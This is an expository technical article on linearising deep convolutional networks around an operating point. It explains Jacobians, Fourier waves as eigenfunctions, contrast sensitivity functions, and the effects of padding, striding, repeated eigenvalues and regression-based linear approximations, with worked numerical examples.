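# Linearising deep networks around an operating point: eigenfunctions, frequency gains and where the method fails

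## Transfer functions, operating points and neural networks

A transfer function gives, for each frequency, the factor by which a system scales a sine wave and the distance by which it shifts the wave. Electrical engineers use transfer functions to describe amplifiers, and optical engineers use them to describe lenses. A transfer function describes a system completely only if the system is both linear and shift invariant, and a deep neural network is not linear. Close to a chosen input, however, the output of most networks changes almost in proportion to small changes in the input, so a matrix of derivatives can stand in for the network there. If that matrix is shift invariant, it has a gain for every frequency, and these gains show which waves the network passes and which it suppresses. Circuit designers have long used the same idea.

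### An amplifier around its resting state

Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Amplifiers*, a lecture from an MIT course on circuits, start from a single transistor. Within its working range the output voltage v_O depends on the input voltage v_I as

v_O = V_S − (K R_L / 2)(v_I − V_T)²

Here V_S is the supply voltage, R_L a resistor, K a constant of the transistor and V_T the voltage at which the transistor begins to conduct. The square makes the circuit nonlinear. For example, with V_S = 5 volts, V_T = 1 volt and K R_L = 2 per volt, the rule is v_O = 5 − (v_I − 1)². If the input rests at 2 volts, the output rests at 4 volts, and this resting state is called the operating point.

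Suppose the input varies slightly around 2 volts. A rise of 0.01 volts lowers the output by 0.0201 volts, and a fall of 0.01 volts raises it by 0.0199 volts. The change in output is very nearly −2 times the change in input, and −2 is the slope of the curve at the operating point. The gain, meaning output amplitude divided by input amplitude, is 2. The minus sign inverts the wave, which for a sine wave is the same as a shift of half a cycle.

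The approximation becomes less accurate as the wobble grows. Raising the input by half a volt lowers the output by 1.25 volts, while lowering it by half a volt raises the output by only 0.75, so a symmetrical wave comes out lopsided. This happens because the squared term turns a sine wave at the input into a main wave plus a second wave at twice the frequency. The second wave has one four-hundredth of the main wave's amplitude for a wobble of 0.01 volts, and one eighth for a wobble of half a volt. The gain also depends on the operating point. With the input resting at 1.5 volts, the same circuit has a slope of −1, half the gain. Agarwal and Lang advise placing the resting state in the middle of the valid input range, which leaves the most room for the signal to swing.

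The output of this formula depends only on the current input, so the toy amplifier has the same gain at every frequency. Real circuits store charge, and high-frequency waves usually come out weaker and later than low-frequency ones. The amplifier's transfer function is its gain and shift at every frequency, all at one operating point.

### Linearity, shift invariance and waves

A system is linear if it satisfies both scaling and additivity. Scaling means that multiplying the input by any factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Additivity means that the response to two inputs together equals the sum of the responses to each alone. Heeger's *Linear Systems Theory* illustrates additivity with two voices. If the inner ear were linear, its response to both voices at once would be the sum of its responses to each.

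The rule y = 3x passes both tests. The rule y = x² fails both, since inputs of 1 and 2 give 1 and 4, and their sum, 3, gives 9 rather than 5. The rule y = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU (rectified linear unit) and is one of the most common components of neural networks. Doubling its input doubles its output, but it fails additivity, since 2 and −2 give 2 and 0, while their sum gives 0 rather than 2. The rule y = 3x + 1 is a straight line but fails the scaling test, since 1 gives 4 and 2 gives 7 rather than 8. This failure is harmless because changes in its input and output, measured from a resting state, satisfy both rules, which is why the amplifier calculation used only changes in voltage.

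Shift invariance is separate from linearity. It means that moving the input moves the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. Squaring every number in a row is shift invariant but not linear. Multiplying each number by its position in the row is linear, but moving the input from (5, 0, 0) to (0, 5, 0) changes the output from (5, 0, 0) to (0, 10, 0), which doubles the value as well as moving it.

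A system with both properties can only do one kind of thing, a convolution: each output is a weighted sum of nearby inputs, with the same weights everywhere. In symbols, y[n] = Σ r[k] x[n − k], where x is the input, y the output and r the list of weights. Heeger (2000), in *Signals, Linear Systems, and Convolution*, gives an example with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Each output is half the present input, plus a quarter of the previous one, plus an eighth of the one before that. A single 1 among zeros produces the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, called the impulse response. A signal that switches from 0 to 1 and stays there produces 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 7/8 and so on. Any signal is a sum of single spikes of various heights at various places, so those three weights fix the response to every possible input. As a matrix, the system has rows that all hold the same weights, each row moved one place along from the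 row above. (At the ends of a finite signal one has to choose a convention, such as wrapping round to the other end.)

A matrix changes the shape of most patterns it acts on. An eigenfunction is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. Heeger's three weights have the following effect on long repeating signals at three frequencies.

| Repeating input | Repeating output | Gain | Delay |
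|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7/8, 7/8, 7/8, 7/8 | 0.875 | none |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3/8, 1/4, −3/8, −1/4 | 0.45 | 34° of a 360° cycle |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3/8, −3/8, 3/8, −3/8 | 0.375 | none |

The constant signal and the fastest alternation are eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 7/8 and 3/8. The wave of intermediate frequency keeps its frequency but is delayed, so its output is not a constant multiple of its input. Eero Simoncelli, in NYU's *Review of Linear Shift-invariant Systems Theory*, accounts for the delay by combining a cosine and a sine into one complex wave, e^(iωn) = cos ωn + i sin ωn, where ω is the frequency. This complex wave is an eigenfunction. Its eigenvalue in the example is 3/8 − i/4, whose magnitude is the gain, 0.45, and whose angle gives the delay. Complex waves of every frequency are eigenfunctions of every linear, shift-invariant system, and their eigenvalues, as a function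 of frequency, are the system's transfer function.

### A neural network near one input

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed list of numbers b, and passes each resulting number separately through a curved or bent function σ, the activation. Training sets the weights and the added numbers by trial on many examples. With two layers the network is

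f(x) = σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

For a network that restores photographs, x is the list of all pixel values in the noisy or blurred photograph, and f(x) is the same list for the restored one. These networks are usually convolutional, meaning that each W is made up of convolutions.

All the nonlinearity lies in σ, and one can treat σ just as the circuit designer treats the transistor. Choose an input x₀ as the operating point and add a small disturbance d. Then

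f(x₀ + d) ≈ f(x₀) + J d,  with  J = D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

J is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. The product is the chain rule written with matrices, and it runs from right to left, in the order the disturbance travels. W₁ mixes the disturbed inputs. D₁ is a diagonal matrix, and each diagonal entry is the slope of σ at the value one first-layer unit has when the input is x₀. D₁ multiplies the disturbance in each unit by that unit's slope, as the transistor multiplied the small signal by −2. W₂ and D₂ repeat these two steps for the second layer.

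Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, works through a network small enough to check by hand, with one input, set to 0.5, and two hidden layers of two units each. The first unit of the first layer has a weight of 1.0 and a slope of 0.740 at this operating point, so a small change in the input changes its output by 0.740 times as much. The second unit has a weight of −0.5 and a slope of about 0.476, which gives a factor of −0.238. The first unit of the second layer weights these two factors by 0.8 and −0.4, for a sum of 0.687, and its own slope of about 0.675 reduces this to 0.464. The factor for the other unit in that layer is only 0.073. A small change in the input therefore affects the second layer almost entirely through its first unit, at least when the input is near 0.5.

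The weights are fixed, so changing the operating point x₀ changes J only through the slopes in the D matrices. With ReLU activations each slope is 1 or 0, depending on whether the unit is on or off, so the expansion is exact until the disturbance is large enough to switch a unit. With smooth activations the error grows gradually with the size of the disturbance, as it did in the amplifier.

This method linearises the network in its inputs, with the weights fixed. The better-known neural tangent kernel describes how a network's outputs change during training, and comes from linearising in the weights with the inputs fixed.

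### Gratings, contrast and the human eye

Vision scientists used the same tools long before anyone applied them to deep networks. Brian Wandell's textbook *Foundations of Vision* (1995) calls linear systems theory the most important theoretical method in the field. Nobody can measure an eye's response to every possible image, but every image is a sum of sine waves. If the eye is roughly linear and shift invariant, measuring its response to a modest set of these waves is enough to predict its response to other images.

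The test pattern is a grating, an image whose brightness or colour varies as a sine wave. For a grating in brightness,

L(x) = L₀ (1 + c cos 2πfx)

where L₀ is the mean brightness, f the spatial frequency and c the contrast, the amplitude of the pattern relative to the mean. If the mean is 100 units and the contrast 0.1, the bars run from 90 to 110. At zero contrast only a uniform grey field remains. For human observers the frequency is usually in cycles per degree of visual angle, since what matters is the size of the bars on the retina.

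An observer's threshold is the contrast at which a grating just becomes visible, and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) is sensitivity plotted against frequency. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2021) cites a lowest threshold of about 0.005 for a standard model of the human observer, or a sensitivity of 200.

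Otto Schade published such a curve in 1956, hoping to predict whether viewers would notice a change in the design of a display. In his account, quoted in the chapter *Pattern Sensitivity* of Wandell's book, the experimenter faded the pattern in, noted the reading when the observer gave a signal, and averaged ten to fifteen such readings in his head before marking the graph. The curve is an inverted U. Sensitivity falls steeply for fine gratings, partly because the lens of the eye blurs them. It also falls a little for very coarse ones, and the cause must be neural, because the optics pass low frequencies without loss. The average peak lies near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6, according to *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference. An ordinary eye chart tests only the high-frequency end of the curve. *Sex & vision I* compares this to testing someone's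 hearing with only the top of a piano keyboard.

The human CSF also has an operating point, the uniform background against which observers detect faint gratings, and the curve changes with that background. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, pooled 18 sets of measurements and needed a model in which sensitivity depends on the brightness and colour of the background, as well as on the pattern's size, flicker and distance from the centre of gaze. The dependence on distance from the centre of gaze also limits shift invariance. The retina samples the image much more densely at its centre than at its edge, so Schade's theory could apply only to a small patch of the visual field.

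The CSF is based on thresholds rather than gain because, as Wandell points out in *Human spatial encoding* (2025), the human visual system has no output that an experimenter can measure directly. Watson (1992), in *Transfer of contrast sensitivity in linear visual networks*, shows that even for a model neuron made of a linear filter and a noise source, contrast sensitivity depends on the noise, the duration of the signal and the chosen standard of performance, as well as the filter's gain. An artificial network does have a measurable output, so one can calculate its gain by dividing the amplitude of the output wave by that of the input wave. Li and colleagues accordingly call the eigenvalues of a network's Jacobian only "conceptually" similar to the CSF.

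### Why the gains are only like a transfer function

For a control engineer, a transfer function describes how a system behaves over time. The textbook system has an internal state h, updated as h[k+1] = A h[k] + B u[k], where u is the input and the matrix A determines what carries over from one moment to the next. When Moon puts a feedforward network into this form, A is zero, so nothing carries over. The network maps one whole image to another, with no resonance or settling time, and the question of stability does not arise. The frequencies in its transfer function are spatial, measured in cycles per pixel across the image. A filter on an image can use pixels on every side, whereas a filter in time, such as Heeger's three weights, can use only the past. The network is therefore more like a lens, whose optical transfer function also describes how much contrast is preserved at each spatial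 frequency.

Unlike a good lens, however, a network may respond to strong and faint gratings with different gains. The gains come from J, which is specific to one operating point. On a uniform grey image, a convolutional network has the same slopes at every position except near the borders, so J can inherit the shift invariance of the convolutions. On a photograph, the slopes vary with position, so J is generally not shift invariant and waves are no longer its eigenfunctions. Even on the grey image, the gains hold only for faint gratings, because a strong one moves the units to parts of their curves with different slopes, and the response may then saturate.

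## Why waves are the eigenfunctions of a network linearised at a uniform image

A convolutional network is shift-invariant, so its Jacobian at a uniform image is too. The eigenfunctions of the Jacobian are therefore waves for any choice of weights, and the weights determine only the eigenvalues.

### From shift invariance to waves

Take a row of N samples closed into a ring, and let T be the matrix that moves every sample one place to the right, with the last sample moving into the first place. Shift invariance of a network f then means that, for every input x,

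f(Tx) = T f(x)

Longer shifts are repeated applications of T, so they need no separate test. Convolutions obey the rule, and so does an activation that applies the same curve at every position. A chain of such steps obeys it too. (Mathematicians call this property equivariance and keep "invariance" for outputs that stay put when the input moves.)

Now add a small disturbance d to x. The rule holds for x + d as well, so f(Tx + Td) = T f(x + d). To first order in d, this says

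f(Tx) + J(Tx) T d = T f(x) + T J(x) d

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. The terms f(Tx) and T f(x) are equal and cancel. What remains holds for every small d, which gives

J(Tx) T = T J(x)

*Aromatic Butcher Series* (2013), a paper on numerical integration, proves this identity for linear symmetries in general, of which shifts are one case.

The identity connects the Jacobians at two different images, x and its shifted copy Tx, and on its own it does not make either of them a convolution. But a uniform image does not change when it moves. There Tx = x, and the identity becomes

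J T = T J

Moving a disturbance and then applying J gives the same result as applying J and then moving it. *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states the general rule that the derivative of a map at a point inherits the map's symmetries that leave that point in place. The argument doesn't cover the other symmetries. In *Discrete Symmetric Planar Dynamics* (2014), which deals with symmetric maps of the plane, the point is the origin, which corresponds to the uniform image here.

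If J commutes with T, then TJ and JT have the same entry in row i and column j, so J[i−1, j] = J[i, j+1]. Each row of J is therefore the row above shifted one place to the right around the ring. Such a matrix is called circulant, and multiplying by it is a convolution on the ring. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) shows that the converse also holds, so a matrix on a ring is circulant exactly when it commutes with shifts.

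Bamieh then finds the eigenfunctions without assuming in advance that they are waves. He starts with T itself. If a shift only multiplies a pattern v by a number μ, then each sample of v is a fixed multiple of its neighbour. N steps around the ring lead back to the starting sample, so μ^N = 1. This equation has N solutions, evenly spaced around the unit circle of the complex plane, and the patterns that belong to them are the complex waves

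v[n] = e^(iωn),  with  ω = 2πm/N  and  m = 0, 1, …, N − 1

These are the waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the ring. Applying J to one of them and then shifting gives

T(Jv) = J(Tv) = μ(Jv)

So T multiplies Jv by μ as well. The N values of μ are all different, so T multiplies only multiples of v by this μ. Therefore Jv = λv for some number λ, and every wave is an eigenfunction of J.

The eigenvalues follow from any one column of J. If a[0], a[1], … is the first column, which is the network's response to a faint spot at the first position, then

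λ(ω) = Σ a[l] e^(−iωl)

This sum is the discrete Fourier transform of the column. A row would do as well, and software can compute one quickly. *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response* (2018) uses the term "CNN transfer function" for a calculation of this kind. The calculation linearises the network about an operating point, uses one backward pass to find the derivative of a chosen combination of outputs with respect to every input, and takes the Fourier transform of that derivative to get an amplitude for each frequency. If the combination is a single output pixel, the derivative is one row of J, the equivalent receptive field of that pixel. At a uniform image all rows hold the same weights, so one pass and one Fourier transform give every gain.

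### A network with eight samples

The following network has eight inputs and eight outputs on a ring.

y = w₂ * tanh(w₁ * x),  w₁ = [−0.25, 1, −0.25],  w₂ = [0.25, 0.5, 0.25]

The star stands for convolution. The filter w₁ sharpens differences by subtracting a quarter of each neighbour, and w₂ blurs them by averaging neighbours. The tanh between the two filters is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope at z is 1 − tanh² z.

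If the input is 0 everywhere, every slope is 1, so J is one convolution followed by the other. Each row of J holds the weights −1/16, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, −1/16. Both filters are symmetric, so their eigenvalues are real: 1 − 0.5 cos ω for the sharpening filter and 0.5 + 0.5 cos ω for the blurring one. The eigenvalue of J is their product.

| Frequency | Samples per cycle | Sharpening filter | Blurring filter | Gain at level 0 | Gain at level 2 |
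|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (uniform) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| π/4 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| π/2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3π/4 | 2⅔ | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| π | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at π/4 because the sharpening filter favours high frequencies and the blurring filter low ones.

In the last column, the operating point moves to a uniform level of 2. The sharpening filter halves a uniform input, so every hidden unit sits at 1, where the slope of tanh is 1 − 0.76² = 0.42. Because all eight slopes are equal, the matrix of slopes D is 0.42 times the identity. Every gain is therefore multiplied by 0.42, and the eigenfunctions are still the same waves.

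### Operating points with a pattern

Suppose instead that one sample is 4 and the other seven are 0. The sharpening filter gives 4 at the spot, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere, so the slopes are about 0.001 at the spot, 0.42 beside it and 1 everywhere else. Raise all eight inputs by the same small amount ε. Starting from the spot and going round the ring, the outputs change by

0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.43, 0.23  (times ε)

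The output for a uniform disturbance now has a dip in it, so the wave of frequency 0 is no longer an eigenfunction. The identity J(Tx) T = T J(x) still holds, so if the spot moves one place, the dip moves with it. But the image with the moved spot is a different operating point with a different Jacobian.

Some patterned images keep part of the shift symmetry. Stripes that alternate between 2 and 0 look the same after a shift of two places, so J commutes with T² but not with T. By the same argument as for T, J can then mix only waves that T² multiplies by the same number, which are those whose frequencies differ by π. For example, this network has zero gain on a uniform image for the disturbance +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε, which is the finest possible pattern. On the stripes, the slopes alternate between 0.07 and 0.42, so the positive and negative parts no longer cancel in the blurring filter, and every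 output changes by −0.26ε, a uniform darkening. A photograph usually has no shift symmetry, so J can mix waves of any frequencies.

### Images, colours and hidden channels

An image can be shifted in two basic directions, right and down, and neither shift changes a uniform image. The eigenfunctions of the network linearised at a uniform image are waves with one frequency along each axis, which are gratings of every orientation that fits the image. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) show that the eigenvalues of a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges are the values of the filter's two-dimensional Fourier transform.

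With colour, a shift moves the red, green and blue values together. For each frequency there are now three waves that T multiplies by the same number, one in each colour, so commuting with T no longer settles how J treats each of them. J can turn a red grating into a mixture of red, green and blue gratings, provided they all have the same frequency. A 3 × 3 matrix P(ω) describes the mixing. Its entry in row c and column d is the Fourier transform of the weights that lead from input colour d to output colour c. Suppose that at one frequency it is

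| | from red | from green | from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| to red | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| to green | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| to blue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A pure red grating comes out with amplitudes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three colours, so it changes hue and is not an eigenfunction. A black-and-white grating, with equal amplitudes in all three, keeps its colour and has gain 0.9. So do a red–green grating, with amplitudes (1, −1, 0) and gain 0.2, and a yellow–blue one, with amplitudes (1, 1, −2) and gain 0.6. An eigenfunction of a colour network is thus a wave multiplied by a colour direction. P(ω) is a different matrix at each frequency, and the proof does not require the colour directions to be the same at every frequency. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) therefore could not assume the directions in advance when they carried out an eigenanalysis of trained restoration networks in *Visual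 Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*.

The images in that study had 128 × 128 pixels and three colours, so their Jacobian is a 49,152 × 49,152 matrix with about 2.4 billion entries. At a uniform image, it can be replaced by 16,384 matrices of size 3 × 3, one per frequency. *LFA applied to CNNs* (Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) compares the time both approaches take for single layers with 16 channels. Decomposing the full matrix took over 400 seconds for a layer of 32 × 32 positions, while working frequency by frequency took 2.3 seconds for a layer of 256 × 256.

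Hidden layers work the same way, with more channels. A layer that turns 3 colours into 8 feature maps has an 8 × 3 matrix at each frequency. The linearised network's matrix at that frequency is the product of the layers' matrices in order, with the activation slopes applied between them. On a uniform image each channel has a single slope, but different channels can have different slopes, so changing the image's level usually doesn't scale all the gains by the same factor.

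A network's gain at each frequency can depend on the level of the uniform image, even though the weights are fixed. Consider a network with two hidden channels, one that blurs with [0.25, 0.5, 0.25] and one that takes differences with [−0.25, 0.5, −0.25]. Each channel passes through tanh, and the output is their sum. At level 0, tanh has slope 1 in both channels, and the two filters add up to a gain of exactly 1 at every frequency. At level 2, the input to tanh is 2 in the blurring channel, where the slope is only 0.07, but still 0 in the difference channel, where the slope is 1. The gain is then 0.07 for a uniform change, 0.54 at π/2 and 1 at π, so the network passes mostly fine detail.

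Other common components do not change the result. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, prove that stacked convolutions without activations still handle each wave separately, even with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. After training, batch normalisation rescales each channel by a fixed factor, so one can absorb it into the neighbouring convolution. Their proofs, like all those above, assume that edges wrap around and that layers keep every sample.

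### Borders

Most real networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it into a ring. The matrix of a convolution then has constant diagonals but no entries that wrap round the corners, a form called Toeplitz. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) states that Fourier waves do not diagonalise convolutions with zero padding.

Opening the eight-sample ring into a line with zeros beyond each end shows how large the error can be. At level 0, a uniform rise of ε changes the outputs by 0.50ε, 0.56ε, 0.50ε and 0.50ε, counting inwards from either end, so only the second sample from each end differs from the ring's value of 0.50ε. At level 2, the changes are 0.12ε, 0.19ε, 0.21ε and 0.21ε, compared with 0.21ε everywhere on the ring. The error is larger because the zeros now act as a dark surround, which raises the hidden unit at each end of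 the line from 1 to 1.5 and lowers its slope from 0.42 to 0.18. The error therefore depends on whether the network codes mid-grey as zero. Even if it does, the constants added by each layer can make the hidden layers non-zero, and the next layer's padding then creates an edge.

Each 5 × 5 filter extends two pixels from its centre, so in an eight-layer network, the deepest that Li and colleagues trained, the borders affect at most the outer 16 pixels. In an image 128 pixels wide, this leaves a central square of 96 × 96 pixels, about 56% of the area, where the rows of J are exactly what they would be without borders. Taking the Fourier transform of a central row therefore avoids the border effects, while an eigendecomposition of the whole matrix includes them.

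Van Betteray and colleagues measured the effect on whole layers by comparing the singular values (amplification factors, defined below) of zero-padded and wrapped layers with 16 channels on grids 4, 8 and 32 samples wide. The two sets clearly differed on the smallest grids, and the difference disappeared as the grid grew, as one would expect, because border pixels make up a smaller share of a larger grid. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) uses the wrapped matrix as an approximation for the same reason. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) proves theorems that relate the largest singular value under the two kinds of padding.

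Those results concern linear layers, but a trained network can also use the border to infer position. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) notes that, in networks that generate images, the padding zeros in a patch reveal how far it is from the edge. In the experiments of *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), zero padding gave networks more information about absolute position than reflecting, repeating or wrapping the image did. If a network's filters together span the whole image, no pixel is far enough from the border to rule out its influence.

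### Striding and aliasing

Many networks shrink the image by keeping only every d-th sample, a step called striding, and enlarge it again later. With d = 2, the uniform pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 and the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 both become 1, 1, so every later layer gives the same output for both. This effect, called aliasing, makes two waves identical if their frequencies differ by a multiple of 2π/d.

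If a network keeps every second sample and then writes each one twice, a single gain per frequency can't describe it, because the output depends on the wave's position as well as its frequency. The repeating pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 becomes 1, 1, −1, −1, which has the same frequency and a larger amplitude. Shifted by one sample, the pattern is 0, 1, 0, −1, and the output is zero because only the zeros are kept.

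As with the striped operating point, a network that strides by d and then restores the original size still commutes with shifts of d places, so it mixes each wave only with its aliases. Tsuzuku and Sato prove the corresponding result for a single strided layer, showing that the input patterns it treats separately are combinations of waves whose indices m differ by multiples of N/d. In two dimensions each such group contains d² waves, or four for a stride of 2, and *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) uses this grouping to obtain an explicit formula.

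Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, plot how frequencies mix for signals of 40 samples. They apply a set of random filters, then the transposed filters, and write the result as a matrix with one row and one column per frequency. With no striding the matrix is diagonal, as the proof requires. A stride of 4 adds diagonals at multiples of 10 steps from the main one, linking each frequency to three others. The size of these extra diagonals measures how far the layer is from having a transfer function, and they turn it into a training objective that suppresses aliasing.

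A simpler remedy is to blur before sampling. The filter w₂ above has zero gain at π, so it would remove the alternating pattern before sampling could make it look uniform. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) lists blurring among several remedies, along with smooth activations and sampling grids that adapt to the image. It includes smooth activations because activations, like the transistor, add waves of higher frequency, which may alias too. This aliasing matters for shifts by a fraction of a pixel and for strong patterns, but it does not affect the Jacobian of a network without striding, since an activation applied pixel by pixel commutes exactly with whole-pixel shifts.

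### Equal eigenvalues

The proof shows that every wave is an eigenfunction, but there can be other eigenfunctions. If two waves have the same eigenvalue, J scales any mixture of them by that eigenvalue, so the mixture is also an eigenfunction.

At level 0, the eight-sample network happens to have the same gain, exactly 0.5, at frequencies 0 and π/2. Adding the uniform pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 to the wave 1, 0, −1, 0 gives the repeating pattern 2, 1, 0, 1, which the network halves to 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5. The mixture is therefore an eigenfunction, although it contains two frequencies.

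Symmetry also makes some eigenvalues coincide. A symmetrical filter has the same eigenvalue for the complex waves with frequencies ω and −ω, so the cosines and sines formed by combining them are also eigenfunctions. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, write the eigenfunctions in real form, as a constant, cosines, sines and the alternating pattern, although their Jacobian is with respect to a network's weights. In two dimensions, an isotropic network treats all orientations alike, and Li and colleagues point out that its eigenfunctions may then be any combination of gratings with the same frequency and different orientations. For example, the plaid made by adding horizontal and vertical gratings of the same frequency is also an eigenfunction.

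When a Jacobian has repeated eigenvalues, a numerical routine can return plaids or blotches as eigenfunctions even if shift invariance holds. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause the same problem, because small errors or border effects are then enough to mix the waves thoroughly. It is safer to test shift invariance directly, by computing how far JT differs from TJ or by feeding in a single grating and checking whether the output contains other frequencies.

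### Complex eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvalue of J can be complex, as it was for Heeger's three weights, and its magnitude is again the gain. In an image, its angle shifts the bars instead of producing a delay. An angle of 180° makes the eigenvalue a negative real number and swaps the light and dark bars.

A network that only shifts the image one place to the right has Jacobian T, whose eigenvalues e^(−iω) all have magnitude 1. A plot of the gains alone would therefore not distinguish it from a network that returns the image unchanged. *Foundations of Polar Linear Algebra* (2026) observes that circular shifts of any length have the Fourier waves as common eigenvectors and differ only in the angles of their eigenvalues.

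An eigenvalue's angle also matters when a skip connection adds the input back. If the rest of the block has eigenvalue λ, the whole block has eigenvalue 1 + λ. The gain without the skip connection is 0.5 for λ = 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5i, but the total gain with it is 1.5 for λ = 0.5, 0.5 for λ = −0.5 and about 1.12 for λ = 0.5i.

In a colour network, a complex eigenvalue can describe a rotation of hue without any displacement. For example, if a network copies red into green, green into blue and blue into red, grey has eigenvalue 1, and the other two eigenvalues have magnitude 1 and angles of 120° and −120°. This is true even at frequency 0, where the image is a uniform tint with no bars to displace.

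Eigenvalues apply only to patterns that a matrix returns in the same form, whereas singular values measure amplification even when the form changes. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input patterns that it turns into perpendicular output patterns, and the singular values are the factors by which their sizes change. The largest singular value is the most that the matrix can amplify any input. Sedghi and colleagues prove that for one channel on a ring, each singular value is the magnitude of an eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues also give the amplification in that case.

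With several channels, the singular values can differ from the eigenvalues. Suppose that at some frequency the red output is 0.6 times the red input plus 0.8 times the green input, and that the green output is always zero. A red grating comes out red with gain 0.6, so 0.6 is an eigenvalue, and the other eigenvalue is 0. But a grating with amplitude 0.6 in red and 0.8 in green, which has total size 1, comes out red with amplitude 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The largest singular value is therefore 1, larger than either eigenvalue, and it belongs to an input whose colour the network changes. The eigenvalues and singular values agree in size if the matrix P(ω) is symmetric, as in the table of red, green and blue above, or more generally if its eigenvectors are perpendicular and complete.

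Eigenvalues suit a network that returns an image of the same kind as its input, and they determine what happens when one applies the linearised network repeatedly to its own output. For questions about sensitivity to small disturbances, singular values are more suitable, and they also exist for a layer whose input and output differ in size, where eigenvalues are undefined. Sedghi and colleagues kept each layer's singular values below a limit during training, and lowered the error of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard test set, from 6.2% to 5.3%.

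Eigenvalues and singular values can react very differently to zero padding. On a ring of eight samples, the one-place shift T has eight eigenvalues of magnitude 1 and eight singular values of 1. On a line with zero padding, the last sample drops off the end instead of returning to the start. Seven of the singular values stay at 1 and only one falls to 0. But eight shifts now turn any input into zeros, so no pattern can return as a non-zero multiple of itself, and all eight eigenvalues are 0. The close agreement that van Betteray and colleagues found on large grids was between singular values. For filters that are far from symmetrical, it does not extend to the eigenvalues of the padded matrix, and the Fourier transform of a central row is a better guide to the gains than those eigenvalues are.

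## Three matrices that are called the linearised network

Published "linearised networks" are often not Jacobians. Li and colleagues distinguish three matrices that can stand in for an image-restoration network, and only one of them consists of derivatives. Let x be a degraded image, x_c the clean original and f(x) the network's restored version. Place many degraded images side by side as the columns of a matrix X, the clean originals as the columns of X_c, and the network's outputs as the columns of Y. The three matrices are:

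- the Jacobian J of f at a uniform grey image
- the regression map, Y X⁺
- the optimal linear restorer, X_c X⁺

X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. When the images are numerous and varied enough for XXᵀ to be invertible, X⁺ equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, as in ordinary linear regression. Multiplying a set of targets by X⁺ then gives the matrix that predicts those targets from X with the least squared error.

The Jacobian predicts the network's response to a faint pattern on grey. The regression map is the matrix that best approximates the network over a set of images. The optimal linear restorer, which can be computed without a network, shows how much of the restoration a matrix could do by itself.

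Li and colleagues apply these definitions to the eye and the network together, so their Jacobian includes the blur of the eye's optics. If the blur halves a grating's amplitude and the network doubles it, the network's gain is 2 but the combined gain is 1.

### One tanh unit

For the one-unit network f(x) = tanh x, each of these linear descriptions is a single number. The slope at 0 is 1. A finite difference with a step of 1, tanh 1 − tanh 0, gives 0.76. A regression over inputs from the standard normal distribution gives about 0.61.

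All three numbers are correct, but they refer to inputs of different sizes. The slope applies to vanishingly small inputs, and 0.76 applies to an input of exactly 1. The regression slope is E[x f(x)] / E[x²], where E is the average over inputs. This equals the average of f(x)/x weighted by x², so large inputs, for which tanh has levelled off, count most. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the regression slope rises to 0.99. Li and colleagues therefore mention regression over low-contrast images as a way to approximate the Jacobian.

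A regression slope can be useful where the derivative is zero or undefined. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, consider a device that outputs only the sign of its input, 1 or −1. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, but its regression slope over standard normal inputs is √(2/π), or about 0.80. ReLU's derivative is also undefined at 0, but its regression slope over the same inputs is 0.5.

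### Gaussian inputs

When the inputs are normally distributed, also called Gaussian, the regression slope equals the average of the slopes at all the inputs. Demir and Björnson give a short proof. A normal density p with mean 0 and variance C satisfies p′(x) = −(x/C) p(x). Therefore

E[x f(x)] / C = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = E[f′(x)]

The middle step is integration by parts, and the boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero quickly. The 0.61 above is thus the average slope of tanh. The slope is 1 at an input of 0, 0.42 at ±1 and 0.07 at ±2.

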